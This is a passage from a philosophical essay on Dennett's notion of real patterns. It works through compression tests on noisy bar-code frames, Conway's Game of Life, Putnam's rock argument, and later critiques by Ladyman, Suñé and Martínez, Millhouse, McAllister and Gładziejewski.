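It takes ten bits to give the number of a dot, since nine bits can distinguish only 512 numbers. At 1% noise, there are about nine exceptions, so listing them takes about 90 bits. Even with a short statement of bar code added, this is far less than the bit map. At 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, and the list alone takes as many bits as the bit map. At 25% it takes 2,250 bits. If we had no other way to record the exceptions, bar code would not count as a real pattern in frame A, even though Dennett says we can see it there.

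However, listing the exceptions wastes bits, because a list puts them in an order that makes no difference to the frame. We could list nine exceptions in 362,880 different orders, so a code that ignores the order saves about 18 bits. With 225 exceptions, it saves more than 1,400 bits.

A simple code already does better than the bit map at 25% noise. We take the dots in pairs and send 0 if both dots fit bar code, 10 if only the first is wrong, 110 if only the second is wrong, and 111 if both are wrong. The receiver can always tell where each pair ends. Both dots fit in about 56% of the pairs, and each of those pairs takes only one digit. On average, the 450 pairs take about 759 bits.

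Information theory also tells us how well the best possible code would do. If each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, the average cost per dot cannot be lower than

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits.

At 25% noise, this comes to 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the frame. The following figures exclude the short description of the bar code pattern itself.

| Noise | Average number of wrong dots | Cost of listing them | Cost with an ideal code |
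|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

At 50% noise, knowing about bar code saves no bits, however we encode the exceptions. Dennett wrote that the description of frame F would on average be only trivially longer than the bit map. That is true with an ideal code, but the list of exceptions in his illustration would be about five times as long as the bit map. A pattern can therefore appear to save nothing under the code we try and still be real, because the test requires only that some code saves bits.

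The saving at 25% noise is only about 170 bits, or 21 characters of text at the eight bits per character that computers commonly use. We would have to describe both bar code and our method of encoding the exceptions in that space. In many programming languages that would be impossible, and bar code would fail the test in frame A taken alone. In a frame a hundred times as large, the saving would be about 17,000 bits, and the program would hardly need to be longer.

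### Patterns that nobody finds

We can prove that some data contain a pattern by producing a short description of them. Proving that they contain no pattern is much harder, and generally impossible for long enough strings. Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so no program can work it out for every string. A practical substitute is to compare particular descriptions, adding the length of each to the length of the corrections it needs.

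Dennett illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he counts one bit per error and nothing for the instruction to repeat. The bit map takes 16 bits. Repeating "01" eight times takes 12 bits, 2 for the pattern and 10 for the errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 10 bits, 8 for the pattern and 2 for the errors, which makes it the best of his three candidates. He does not consider a better description, "01101110" repeated twice, which takes 8 bits and has no errors. The best description is easy to miss even for a string of sixteen digits, so Dennett had good reason not to make the reality of a pattern depend on anyone finding it.

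Frame F may contain a pattern of this sort. In a note, Dennett explains that a computer's "random" numbers usually come from a short program, so anyone with the program can reproduce them exactly. The noise in his frames was of this kind, so his printing program, with the settings he used for frame F, would reproduce every dot. If the program and settings took fewer than 900 bits, frame F would pass the test. They would probably take more, but they would easily be shorter than the bit map of a much larger frame. So a frame could have a real pattern even though describing it as bar code with exceptions saves nothing. Brons avoided this complication by using genuinely random numbers.

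Brons also argues that we should think of the noise in Dennett's analogy as hiss, which is part of a sound recording from the start, rather than as interference, which spoils a signal that was clean to begin with. Dennett's program did spoil a clean pattern, but in Brons's view, with beliefs the messy data come first and the pattern is an idealisation. The compression test fits this reading, since its result doesn't depend on how the data arose. A series of coin tosses that happened to match frame D dot for dot would contain bar code just as frame D does. Dennett himself went on to print similar frames by a process that did not start from bar code.

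### Three attitudes to noise

So far the aim has been an exact copy, but Dennett points out that we do not always want one. If we care about every detail, the pattern in frame A is bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. If we care how much noise there is but not where it falls, the pattern is bar code with 25% noise, and frames A and C count as the same, although they probably differ in more than 300 dots. If we ignore the noise, the pattern is simply bar code.

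Listing the exceptions in frame A takes about 730 bits even with an ideal code, while stating the noise as a whole-number percentage takes seven bits and ignoring it takes none. But a short description is not enough to establish that the pattern is real, because we could call frame F "bar code" just as briefly. We are justified in leaving out the exceptions in frame A because describing it as bar code would still save bits if we included them.

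Sometimes we want to remove the noise altogether, as a copy editor does with spelling mistakes. Dennett included a badly misspelt sentence in his paper to illustrate this, so he needed the editor to leave its mistakes in. He did not care which mistakes were printed, as long as there were some.

Which attitude makes sense depends on how much errors matter and how much effort it takes to avoid them. In an example Dennett borrows from William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects has to track them one at a time, but an anteater can treat an area full of ants as a single source of food. For the anteater, the position of each ant is noise. Similarly, engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate, because the calculations are easier and the errors rarely matter.

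Our interests therefore affect which real patterns we use, but not whether a description is shorter than the bit map. Two people who bet on the next dot using different patterns may both make money. This leaves room for a great many real patterns, especially since, as McAllister (2026) points out in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, we can divide any data set into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways.

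### The Game of Life

Rows of dots are very different from people with beliefs, so Dennett used an example in between, the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. Time advances in ticks, and one rule determines each cell's next state from how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. Otherwise, it will be off.

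For example, suppose three cells in a horizontal line are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have only one each, so they turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it will be horizontal again.

Predicting the grid this way is equivalent to taking the physical stance, and it never fails. The grid has no hidden state and no randomness, so anyone who applies the rule correctly can predict the grid as far ahead as they are willing to calculate.

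A glider is a group of five cells that goes through a cycle of shapes. After four ticks the original shape reappears one cell further down and one cell to the right. The cells themselves cannot move, and after eight ticks the glider has none of its original cells, but we can still treat it as one travelling object. To find out where it will be after 400 ticks, we divide by four and move it 100 cells diagonally. If we instead applied the rule to every cell on a 200-by-200 grid, we would have to apply it 16 million times.

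The easier method is less certain, because it works only if nothing gets in the glider's way. Another common object, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Stray debris can break both eaters and gliders. Generalisations about these objects, unlike the rule for cells, therefore need qualifications such as "usually".

In principle, one could build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. A viewer far enough away to take in the whole pattern would see only a hazy glow. The machine could run a program that plays chess against itself.

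Someone who guessed that the glow was a computer could stop tracking gliders and predict its behavior from its symbols and machine states, as a programmer would. Someone who also worked out which symbols stood for which chess moves could take the intentional stance and look for White's best move. Dennett contrasts doing this in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which would mean applying the rule about a billion billion times. But these predictions could fail, because debris might break the machine mid-game or its program might play badly.

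Dennett calls patterns like the chess game intellectual rather than visual, and squinting at the screen would not help anyone find them. He compares the observer to a cryptographer with a new piece of coded text, who may have to try several fanciful interpretations before one works.

### Fewer bits or less work?

Something with a short description can still be hard to predict. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, not on its running time. In the Game of Life, the starting arrangement and the rule are enough to reproduce everything that happens afterwards. For the grid of 40,000 cells, they take a little over 40,000 bits, whereas a bit map of all 400 ticks takes 16 million. We get this compression without mentioning gliders. If the grid contains only one glider, we can compress even further, reducing the starting arrangement to about 20 bits by giving the glider's position,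 direction and current shape.

So gliders shorten the description, but it is less clear that chess does. "White will take the queen" gives us almost no information about the machine's 10<sup>13</sup> cells. To reproduce them all, we would have to add a complete plan of the machine and its program. But then we could work out every move from the rule, and the chess description would be redundant. The chess player impresses Dennett because the intentional stance saves so much calculation, but his test does not measure that saving.

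This matters for the reply to Nozick. A shorter description is shorter for Martians too, but Martians who can calculate anything don't need a quicker method. Even so, one method objectively takes fewer steps than another, and some later definitions of a real pattern count computing effort as well as length.

Dennett could also apply his test to a smaller set of data. Suppose the machine announces each move with a stream of gliders, and we want to record only these streams. Once we have explained which stream stands for which move, we can record a long series of games in chess notation, which takes far fewer bits than a bit map of the streams, so the chess pattern passes the test. The same approach seems right for people. We can't work out where every particle in Ann's body is from her belief that it will rain, but the belief may help us describe what she does briefly. So we have to say which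 data a belief is supposed to be a pattern in before we can ask whether it is a real pattern.

### Is the Game of Life a good model?

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, James Ladyman thinks that real patterns are a good guide to how science describes the world, but that the Game of Life is in some ways a misleading example. We know exactly what the game's bottom level is. It consists of a finite number of cells, each on or off, which together determine everything else. Science has no agreed equivalent. A gas consists of molecules, but molecules have parts, and our most fundamental physics consists of two separate theories, the Standard Model and general relativity. Ladyman adds that we should not assume the world has a bottom level at all.

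If he is right, there is no bit map in nature for us to compare our descriptions with. But the test only needs a description more detailed than the pattern, not the most detailed one possible. Boyle's law, Ladyman's own example, shows this. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, at least approximately and if the volume changes slowly. We can use the law to shorten a table of pressures and volumes, whatever molecules turn out to consist of. In replying to Nozick, it even helps to know the bottom level, because we know the complete physics of the Game of Life and it still contains gliders.

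Ladyman also distinguishes patterns in the Game of Life from scientific patterns, which lose information. The gas laws describe a gas quite well with three quantities, but we could not use these to recover the state of its roughly 10<sup>23</sup> particles. We can work out exactly which five cells are on from a glider's position, direction and shape. This is a fair point about gliders, but it doesn't apply to the chess player. The positions of the pieces on the board leave almost all of the machine's cells undetermined, so the chess player is like a gas or a person in this respect.

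Ladyman also complains that the cells do not really interact. When the Game of Life runs on a computer, the processor, rather than the neighbouring cells, turns a cell on, and the details of the processor make no difference to the game. Living things, by contrast, have to exploit physical and chemical mechanisms to survive. Dennett's argument about description does not depend on whether the cells interact, since a glider shortens the description however the computer works. But Ladyman's objection does mean we cannot infer from gliders that beliefs cause anything.

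Dennett never answered these criticisms in print. He had planned to respond to every chapter of the volume for which Ladyman wrote his, but died before he could, according to an interview with an editor of the volume (University of Arizona, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026).

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the Game of Life provides only one kind of data. We can detect a glider only by looking at the cells, whereas scientists usually look for independent signs that a thing exists. Ladyman gives the example of atoms, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré and others refused to accept until several quite different methods of counting them gave matching results. Compressing a single set of measurements, however well, would not have provided the same evidence.

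We can have a stronger case that beliefs are real than that gliders are, because separate kinds of evidence can point to the same belief. If Ann believes that it will rain, she may tell a friend so, take an umbrella and bring in the washing. We could observe any one of these without the others. When all three point to the same belief, their agreement is a reason to think the belief is real. Neither the frames nor the Game of Life can illustrate this kind of reason.

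## Can any test separate real patterns from the rest?

Whether a frame has a description shorter than its bit map depends on the language of the description, and any frame can have a short description if we may choose any language. Similarly, we can ask whether chess notation shortens a record of the glider streams only after someone has said which stream stands for which move. If we may interpret objects however we like, almost any object can carry almost any pattern. Several philosophers have proposed stricter tests than Dennett's, but McAllister argues that none of them can work.

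### How much the language matters

Let *K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string *x* in language U, and *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) the same for language V. Suppose that each language is universal, which means that it can express every possible program. The invariance theorem states that there is then a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

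The constant is the length of a translator between the languages, so it depends on U and V but not on *x*. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez rely on this result when they call Kolmogorov complexity an objective measure.

However, the theorem sets no upper limit on *c*. Suppose we build in a command for frame F, as before, so that the one-digit program "1" prints the frame and every other program is an old program with "0" added at the front. In the new language, the complexity of frame F is one bit, and no other string's complexity rises by more than one bit. The theorem holds for these two languages with a constant of about 900 bits, and it gives us no reason to prefer the old one.

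One common remedy, which Suñé and Martínez mention, is to use a universal machine too small for tricks of this kind. This is sensible in practice, but we measure a machine's size by describing it, which also requires a language.

A large saving depends less on the choice of language. If a description saves a hundred million bits in one language, some description in the other language saves at least a hundred million minus *c*. The saving could disappear only if the translator were about a hundred million bits long, so the choice of language is unlikely to affect whether a huge record of human behaviour counts as having a pattern. Even when savings are large, though, two strings whose complexities differ by less than 2*c* may be ranked in the opposite order in another language.

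### The rock that runs any program

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the range of states the rock passes through in the first minute after 12:00, *s*<sub>2</sub> the range for the second minute, and so on up to *s*<sub>7</sub>, which ends at 12:07. If we want the rock to run a program that alternates between two states, A and B, we can define A as "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub> or *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>" and B as "*s*<sub>2</sub> or *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>".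 The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA. With a longer list of definitions, we could make it go through the positions of a famous chess game, or through Ann's beliefs as the clouds gathered.

If a system had every pattern that some interpretation could find in it, higher-level descriptions would be useless. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, gives the example of a robot in an obstacle course. Knowing which route-finding program the robot runs ought to help us predict its path, but it can't if the robot also runs every other route-finding program. Similarly, Ann's belief that it would rain could not explain why she took an umbrella if, under another interpretation, she equally believed that it would stay dry.

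Chalmers objects that a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If the rock had been a little warmer at 12:03, it might not have gone on to the state that the program requires. He prefers this to the more obvious objection, that "*s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>3</sub> or *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>" is not a natural state. He finds that objection hard to make precise because he knows of no suitable objective distinction between natural and unnatural states.

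But Chalmers shows that an object can easily meet this demand. It needs only a reliable clock and a "dial", his term for any part that stays in its starting position, such as marks on a rock. The combinations of clock and dial readings provide enough states to represent every state of the program, including those the run never reaches, and as the clock advances, the object moves from each state to the right successor. Chalmers concludes that philosophers should define running a program in terms of a more demanding class of programs.

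### Prediction and redundancy

Putnam's list of states stops at 12:07. We can't use it to predict whether the rock will be in A or B a minute later, because we haven't yet decided which of the two its next state will count as. This suggests requiring a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it must support successful predictions about cases not yet observed.

James Ladyman and Don Ross did so in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). In their definition, which Creţu, in *Natural Kinds as Real Patterns*, quotes in full, a pattern is real if and only if:

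1. it is projectible; and
2. we can model it in a way that tells us something about some pattern *D*, using an encoding with less logical depth than *D*'s bit map, and no physically possible device could project *D* by working from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

The logical depth of a string is the number of steps it takes to produce the string from its shortest program. Ladyman and Ross therefore count computing effort, which Dennett's test leaves out. One thing projects another if we can compute the second from the first. For example, the present positions and velocities of the planets project the position of Mars next year. A pattern has to do this for several unobserved inputs, so that a table pairing one input with one output will not qualify. Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because a table could still pair one large input that bundles all the inputs with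 one large output that bundles all the outputs. They think the program that does the computing must also be very short.

The rest of the definition is meant to exclude redundant patterns. Ladyman and Ross wanted to count as real all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data exactly. The phrase "physically possible device" also matters for Nozick's Martians. If no physically possible device could collect and process the data on every particle in Wall Street, the Martians' method would not make belief redundant under this definition.

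McAllister objects to using the conclusions of current physics to decide which patterns are real, because he thinks patterns in data are our only evidence of what the world contains. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to start from nothing, but Ladyman and Ross think metaphysics should begin from what science has already found out.

### A string that is half junk

Suñé and Martínez found that the definition lets in patterns it should exclude. To show this, they replaced logical depth with the more usual Kolmogorov complexity, which makes no difference to their example. They write *K*(*D*|*P*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *D* when it can use *P* as an input. The information that *P* carries about *D* is the number of bits this saves:

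*I*(*D*:*P*) = *K*(*D*) − *K*(*D*|*P*).

In their simplified version of Ladyman and Ross's definition, *P* is real if and only if there is some data set *D* such that *I*(*D*:*P*) > 0, and there is no *Q* for which *K*(*D*|*Q*) = 0 and *K*(*Q*) < *K*(*P*). In words, *P* must contain some information about the data, and nothing simpler than *P* may be enough to reconstruct them in full.

Their example starts with three random strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together, these form a 600-megabyte string A. The data set *D* is A followed by an exact copy of A, so it is 1,200 megabytes long, but a program of little more than 600 megabytes can print it. Finally, they make a 400-megabyte string *Q* by joining A1 to 200 megabytes of random digits unrelated to *D*.

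| String | Size | Still needed to produce *D* | Information about *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | almost nothing | about 600 MB |
| A1 | 200 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB |
| *Q* | 400 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB |

*Q* passes the test even though half of it is junk. It carries information about *D* because it contains A1, and nothing simpler than *Q* can produce the whole of *D*, since that takes at least 600 megabytes. We could add almost 400 megabytes of junk to A1 and the result would still pass.

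The definition goes wrong because it compares *Q* only with strings that tell us everything about *D*. Suñé and Martínez compare it with strings that tell us whatever *Q* does. They call *Q* dispensable for *D* if there is another pattern *P* such that

*K*(*D*|*P*,*Q*) = *K*(*D*|*P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*).

A pattern *Q* is dispensable for a data set *D* if there is a simpler pattern *P* such that, once we have *P*, adding *Q* saves no further bits. Under the replacement definition, a pattern is real if and only if it carries information about at least one data set for which it is not dispensable. Here, *Q* is dispensable for *D* because A1 is simpler and adding *Q* to A1 saves nothing.

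The new definition removes the junk, but it still admits many overlapping patterns. A1 counts as real, and so does any long stretch of A, since no simpler string carries the same information. Someone who already has A needs none of these pieces, so it is doubtful that the definition fully excludes redundancy. Suñé and Martínez want A1 to count, because discovering that it occurs twice would be a step towards understanding *D*. They compare it to CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the letter C is unusually often followed by G. Biologists study these islands even though their locations are not enough to reconstruct a genome.

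Under this definition, the Martians' physics does not undermine the claim that beliefs are real patterns. Suppose *D* is a record of what Ann says and does over a year, and a list of her beliefs and desires carries information about it. A complete physical description of Ann and her surroundings would carry all that information and more, but it would be far more complex than the list, so it would not make the list dispensable. Only something simpler could do that, such as a better psychological theory, or the same list without the beliefs that made no difference to anything she did.

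Suñé and Martínez point out a weakness that their definition shares with its predecessors. Writing any random string down twice produces a data set for which the string is indispensable, so by their definition the string is a real pattern. They conclude that the data must come from the world, but leave open what that requires. If somebody stored *Q* on two computers, the data on those computers would come from the world and would contain *Q* twice. It seems right to call *Q* a real pattern in those data, but wrong to infer that it is a real pattern in *D*. It would be safer to call a pattern real in certain data than to call it real without qualification.

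### How long is the interpretation?

None of this directly limits how we may interpret an object. Tyler Millhouse proposed a limit in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). According to the Santa Fe Institute, he argues that compressibility is not enough, because scientists often have to interpret data before they can find a pattern in it, and the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures this complexity by the length of the shortest program that takes the system's physical state as input and outputs the matching state of the higher-level model.

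Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* quotes his explanation that such a program will be short when the physical states that stand for the same thing are similar to one another and different from those that stand for something else. In Putnam's rock, *s*<sub>1</sub> need not resemble *s*<sub>3</sub> any more than it resembles *s*<sub>2</sub>, so the program would have to describe each range of states. If the rock contains a clock, a short program can read the minutes and check whether the number is odd or even. But then the interpretation is not contrived, because a clock really does alternate between odd and even minutes.

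A clock gives only the elapsed time, so an interpretation that reads a chess game into it has to supply every move, at about five bits per move if there are around thirty legal moves to choose from. We could replace this list of moves with a chess program and use the clock only to determine how many moves to play, but the moves would still come from the interpretation. In Suñé and Martínez's notation, *K*(game|rock) is about the same as *K*(game), so the rock carries almost no information about the game. For the chess computer in the Game of Life, by contrast, we need a key for reading the board from the cells, and the same key works for every game.

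The length of the interpreting program depends on the language, and somebody could invent a language with the rock's list of moves built in. The invariance theorem helps more here than it did with a single frame, because if the games are against unpredictable opponents, the list gets longer with each new game while the constant in the theorem stays the same.

The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the danger of over-interpretation with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The signal seems to me a better example of a pattern that is not projectible. The scanner's software tests thousands of small regions separately, so a few are likely to pass by chance, and a second scan would probably have picked out different ones.

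Multiply realisable states do worse on Millhouse's measure than on Dennett's test. If the physical states that realise a belief have little in common, a program that recognises the belief from them will be long. But length is a matter of degree. A program that recognised every spoken order for 500 shares, in any voice or accent, would also be long, but far shorter than a list of all the possible sounds.

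Compression also comes in degrees. Millhouse added more and more noise to a checkerboard picture that took up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The compressed files took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. The only obvious cutoff is at the last picture, where compression saves nothing.

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse questions whether higher-level models are compressed versions of fine-grained data, and argues that data scientists' practice undermines this traditional justification for real patterns. The chess computer in the Game of Life raised the same doubt. Measuring the interpretation avoids this problem, because a key can be short even if the chess description leaves out nearly everything about the cells.

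### Are all patterns equally real?

McAllister rejects any attempt to separate real patterns from others. Let *E* be a data set and *P* any pattern of the same length. Subtracting *P* from *E* leaves a remainder *R*, so *E* = *P* + *R*. This works for every *P*, and scientists often divide the same data in several ways.

The height of the sea surface varies in several patterns, and an oceanographer studying any one of them can treat the others as noise. Measurements show a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator compared with the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. The sea is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. At the Panama Canal, the Pacific end is about 20 centimetres higher than the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides, winds and water density.

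McAllister sees no principled way to separate real patterns from the rest. Every pattern is in the data, with some noise left over, and any limit we set on that noise, such as 10%, would only reflect our own choice. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

We can test this on frame D, which is bar code with 1% noise. A checkerboard of alternating single black and white dots matches about five dots and misses about five in each run of ten black or ten white dots, so it is "in" the frame with about 50% noise. Recording the exceptions dot by dot takes about 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and we would still have to describe the checkerboard. With bar code, the exceptions take only about 73 bits.

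We can subtract either pattern from the frame, but only bar code helps us describe it. The exceptions to the checkerboard are regular, so a cleverer code could shorten the list of them. But it would do so by exploiting the black and white squares of bar code, and mentioning the checkerboard would then waste bits.

Separating real patterns from the rest does not require an arbitrary limit on noise. At 49% noise, bar code would save about a quarter of a bit in one frame, far less than it takes to describe the pattern. In a thousand such frames it would save about 260 bits, which might be enough. At 50% it would save nothing, however many frames we had. The choice of language affects how much data we need before a faint pattern saves more bits than its description takes, but it can't make the checkerboard useful for describing bar code.

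McAllister makes a similar objection to projectibility. Suppose two patterns fit some data with the same amount of noise, but in new data one fits as well as before and the other fits worse. He points out that the second pattern is still in the new data, only with more noise, and asks why the original noise level should decide which is real. It doesn't have to, because on McAllister's own account Dennett required predictions that are better than chance. In frame D, someone who uses bar code to bet on the next dot wins about 99 times in 100, while someone who uses the checkerboard wins about half the time, which is no better than chance.

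He also imagines a data set containing every observation ever made in science. He thinks success in prediction is irrelevant to what the world contains, because the order in which we made the observations can't affect it. But a pattern that would have predicted the later observations from the earlier ones also shortens the description of the complete set, so we could still use compression to tell it apart from a pattern that fitted only the first few observations.

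### Changing the noise

McAllister's argument against compression itself is harder to answer. Suppose that some structure in the world causes pattern *P*, that other causes supply the noise, and that *P* gives a shorter description of the data than a rival pattern *Q*, which nothing caused. Now suppose that different causes supply the noise and bring the data much closer to *Q*. The original structure still causes *P*, but *Q* now gives the shorter description. McAllister concludes that compression cannot tell us which patterns correspond to structures in the world, because the answer changes with the noise.

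Suppose one program prints a frame of bar code, and another then flips dots until the frame is a checkerboard with nine exceptions. Describing the frame as bar code with about 50% noise now saves no bits, even though it started out as bar code. Describing it as a checkerboard with nine exceptions saves more than 800 bits.

However, the checkerboard now has a cause, which is the second program. If the flips had been random, the chance of a checkerboard this good would have been less than one in 2<sup>800</sup>. McAllister himself holds that every pattern in the data has a cause in the world. So the checkerboard is a real pattern in the new frame, and the compression test correctly picks it out.

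McAllister is right about the bar code, though. It helped produce the frame, and we could not discover this by compressing the frame. We would need other data, such as a record of what the first program printed before the second one interfered. A pattern that saves bits is real in the data it compresses, but a structure that usually produces the pattern may have been at work even when the pattern saves none. We therefore need more than one data set to find out what structures the world contains, which is why Ladyman puts so much weight on agreement between different kinds of measurement.

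McAllister also argues directly that all patterns are real, on the grounds that the world causes the whole of the data and so must cause every part into which we can divide them. This does not follow, because some ways of dividing the data match separate causes and others are only arithmetic. For example, we can write a shopper's £50 payment as £80 minus £30 even if nobody bought anything for £80.

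McAllister has a better case for saying that the same data can contain many real patterns. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the dark lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere leaves in the spectrum, treating them as noise. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines in their old records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. This counts against any definition that allows only one real pattern in a data set, as McAllister thinks Ladyman and Ross's does. But the ozone lines still differ from the checkerboard. They appear at the same wavelengths in one record after another, so describing them once saves bits in all the records.

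### Patterns in what we see and hear

Gładziejewski uses compression to explain how people come to see the world as containing cats, doors and other people. He argues that the brain extracts real patterns from sensory signals. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of what causes that input.

The link with compression is that we can treat probabilities as lengths. In an efficient code, something with probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so likely things get short descriptions. For a model *M* of some data *D*, the length of the model plus the length of its corrections is then:

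*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) ≈ −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*M*) − log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*D*|*M*).

Suppose a model has a probability of 1/8 before we see the data, and gives the data a probability of 1/16. Describing the model and then the data takes 3 + 4 = 7 bits. A rival that starts with a probability of 1/2, but gives the data a probability of only 1/1,024, takes 1 + 10 = 11 bits. By Bayes' theorem, the first model is now sixteen times as probable as the second, because a difference of four bits is a factor of 2⁴. So searching for the most probable explanation of the data is the same as searching for the shortest description. Gładziejewski argues that the brain does this approximately, by favouring models that predict its input well without becoming too complex.

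He illustrates the result with a room that contains a cat, a pizza and a dusty cupboard. We could in principle treat the cat's whiskers, the pizza's crust and the dust as parts of a single object. But if we know how the cat's paws are moving, we can predict where its body and tail will go, whereas we can't predict anything about the whiskers from the crust. We can also describe many parts of the cat at once by saying "The cat is asleep", and no comparable sentence describes the strange object. A brain that looks for short descriptions will therefore pick out cats as objects.

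If the account is correct, it explains why we notice some of McAllister's endless patterns and not others. It can't show that the patterns we notice are the real ones, because a critic could reply that compression seems a good test to us only because our brains work that way. Gładziejewski answers that we are not free to find whatever patterns we like, because a pattern has to be in the sensory signal before the brain can use it, and a bad model leads to errors.

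Gładziejewski accepts that, on his view, doors and cats are as real for a brain in a vat as they are for you. If a computer feeds that brain exactly the signals that your brain gets, the same models compress both streams equally well. He calls his view a Kantian realism because it concerns the world as it appears to us. Applied to belief, it would show that there is a real pattern in what we see and hear of Ann. Creatures with different senses would have different data, so we would still have to show that they could find the pattern too.

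### Do the observer's interests matter?

Gładziejewski grants that goals and limitations partly determine which patterns people use, because evolution and experience have shaped the kinds of models our brains build. He calls our ordinary picture of the world "a view from somewhere" and suggests that its features range from those that mainly describe the world to those that mainly project our own reactions onto it. When we look at a baby, for example, its location is near the descriptive end of this range and its cuteness is near the other.

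Belief seems more like location than like cuteness. Knowing that a baby is cute mostly helps us predict what the adults around it will do, such as smile and lean over the cot. Knowing that Ann believes it will rain helps us predict what Ann will do, even if nobody is looking at her. Cuteness can still be a real pattern, but in data about the people who react to the baby.

Curtis-Trudel uses an example from the logician Gottlob Frege to show that a description can depend on a way of regarding something without being arbitrary. If I hand you a pile of playing cards and ask "How many?", you can't answer until you know whether I mean cards or packs. The pile may be fifty-two cards and one pack. My interests settle which question you should answer, but they don't change the number of cards. Curtis-Trudel argues that, in the same way, the claim that a machine runs a certain program can be informative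 once the context has fixed how to read the machine's states.

This defence works only if we fix the reading before we look at the results. Putnam matched the rock's states to the program's after the rock had gone through them, so the match was bound to succeed. If we had chosen the ranges of states for A and B in advance, the rock would almost certainly not have alternated between them.

Creţu argues that something can be objective without being independent of human minds. People can classify flags in a way that everyone can check, although there would be no flags without people. She also describes a kind of independence from particular theories. Physicists had established that there were positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, before they agreed on what positrons were. They later gave up the theory that a positron is a kind of hole, but still accepted that positrons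 exist. Similarly, Dennett and Fodor disagreed about what a belief is, but they could have agreed that Ann believes it will rain.

In Creţu's account, though, this independence exists only within a research tradition, a body of shared assumptions about what there is and how to study it. Dennett and Fodor shared the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs. Martians might not share it, so agreement among philosophers on Earth does not answer Nozick.

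Interests could be a bigger problem if we also chose our data according to them, since the right choice of data can make any string a real pattern. To guard against this, somebody with no concept of belief could collect the data, for example by leaving cameras and microphones running in many people's homes. Describing the recordings in terms of beliefs would require a long key connecting beliefs and desires with words and movements, but we would need most of it only once for all the speakers of a language, and it might save bits in every recording. Nobody has calculated the saving, but we predict one another so well from so little information that it is reasonable to expect a large one.

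## Must the pattern lie inside the agent, or is behaviour enough?

Cameras and microphones in people's homes would record what they do and say, but not what goes on in their brains. If we can describe the recordings more briefly by talking about beliefs, there is a real pattern in how people behave. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs would not be real unless a matching pattern also existed in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a different and better pattern there, after which we would stop talking about beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that both went further than the evidence allowed.

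### Sentences in the head

Ann's belief that it will rain would be a sentence in Fodor's language of thought, also called Mentalese. That sentence would be a physical structure with a part that stands for rain, just as the English sentence contains the word "rain". Dennett joked that a well-tuned "syntactoscope" would detect these structures by their form alone.

Inner sentences would explain how a brain can reason. Suppose Ann believes that if it rains the washing will get wet, and she hears rain on the roof. Her brain now contains one inner sentence that matches the first half of another. A mechanism that responds only to matching shapes can copy the second half, and Ann comes to believe that the washing will get wet.

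They would also explain why our predictions sometimes fail. An orderly process in the brain produces the behaviour, and then slips, tiredness and our own mistakes of observation blur it. Dennett produced his first six frames in a similar way, by adding noise to a bar code pattern.

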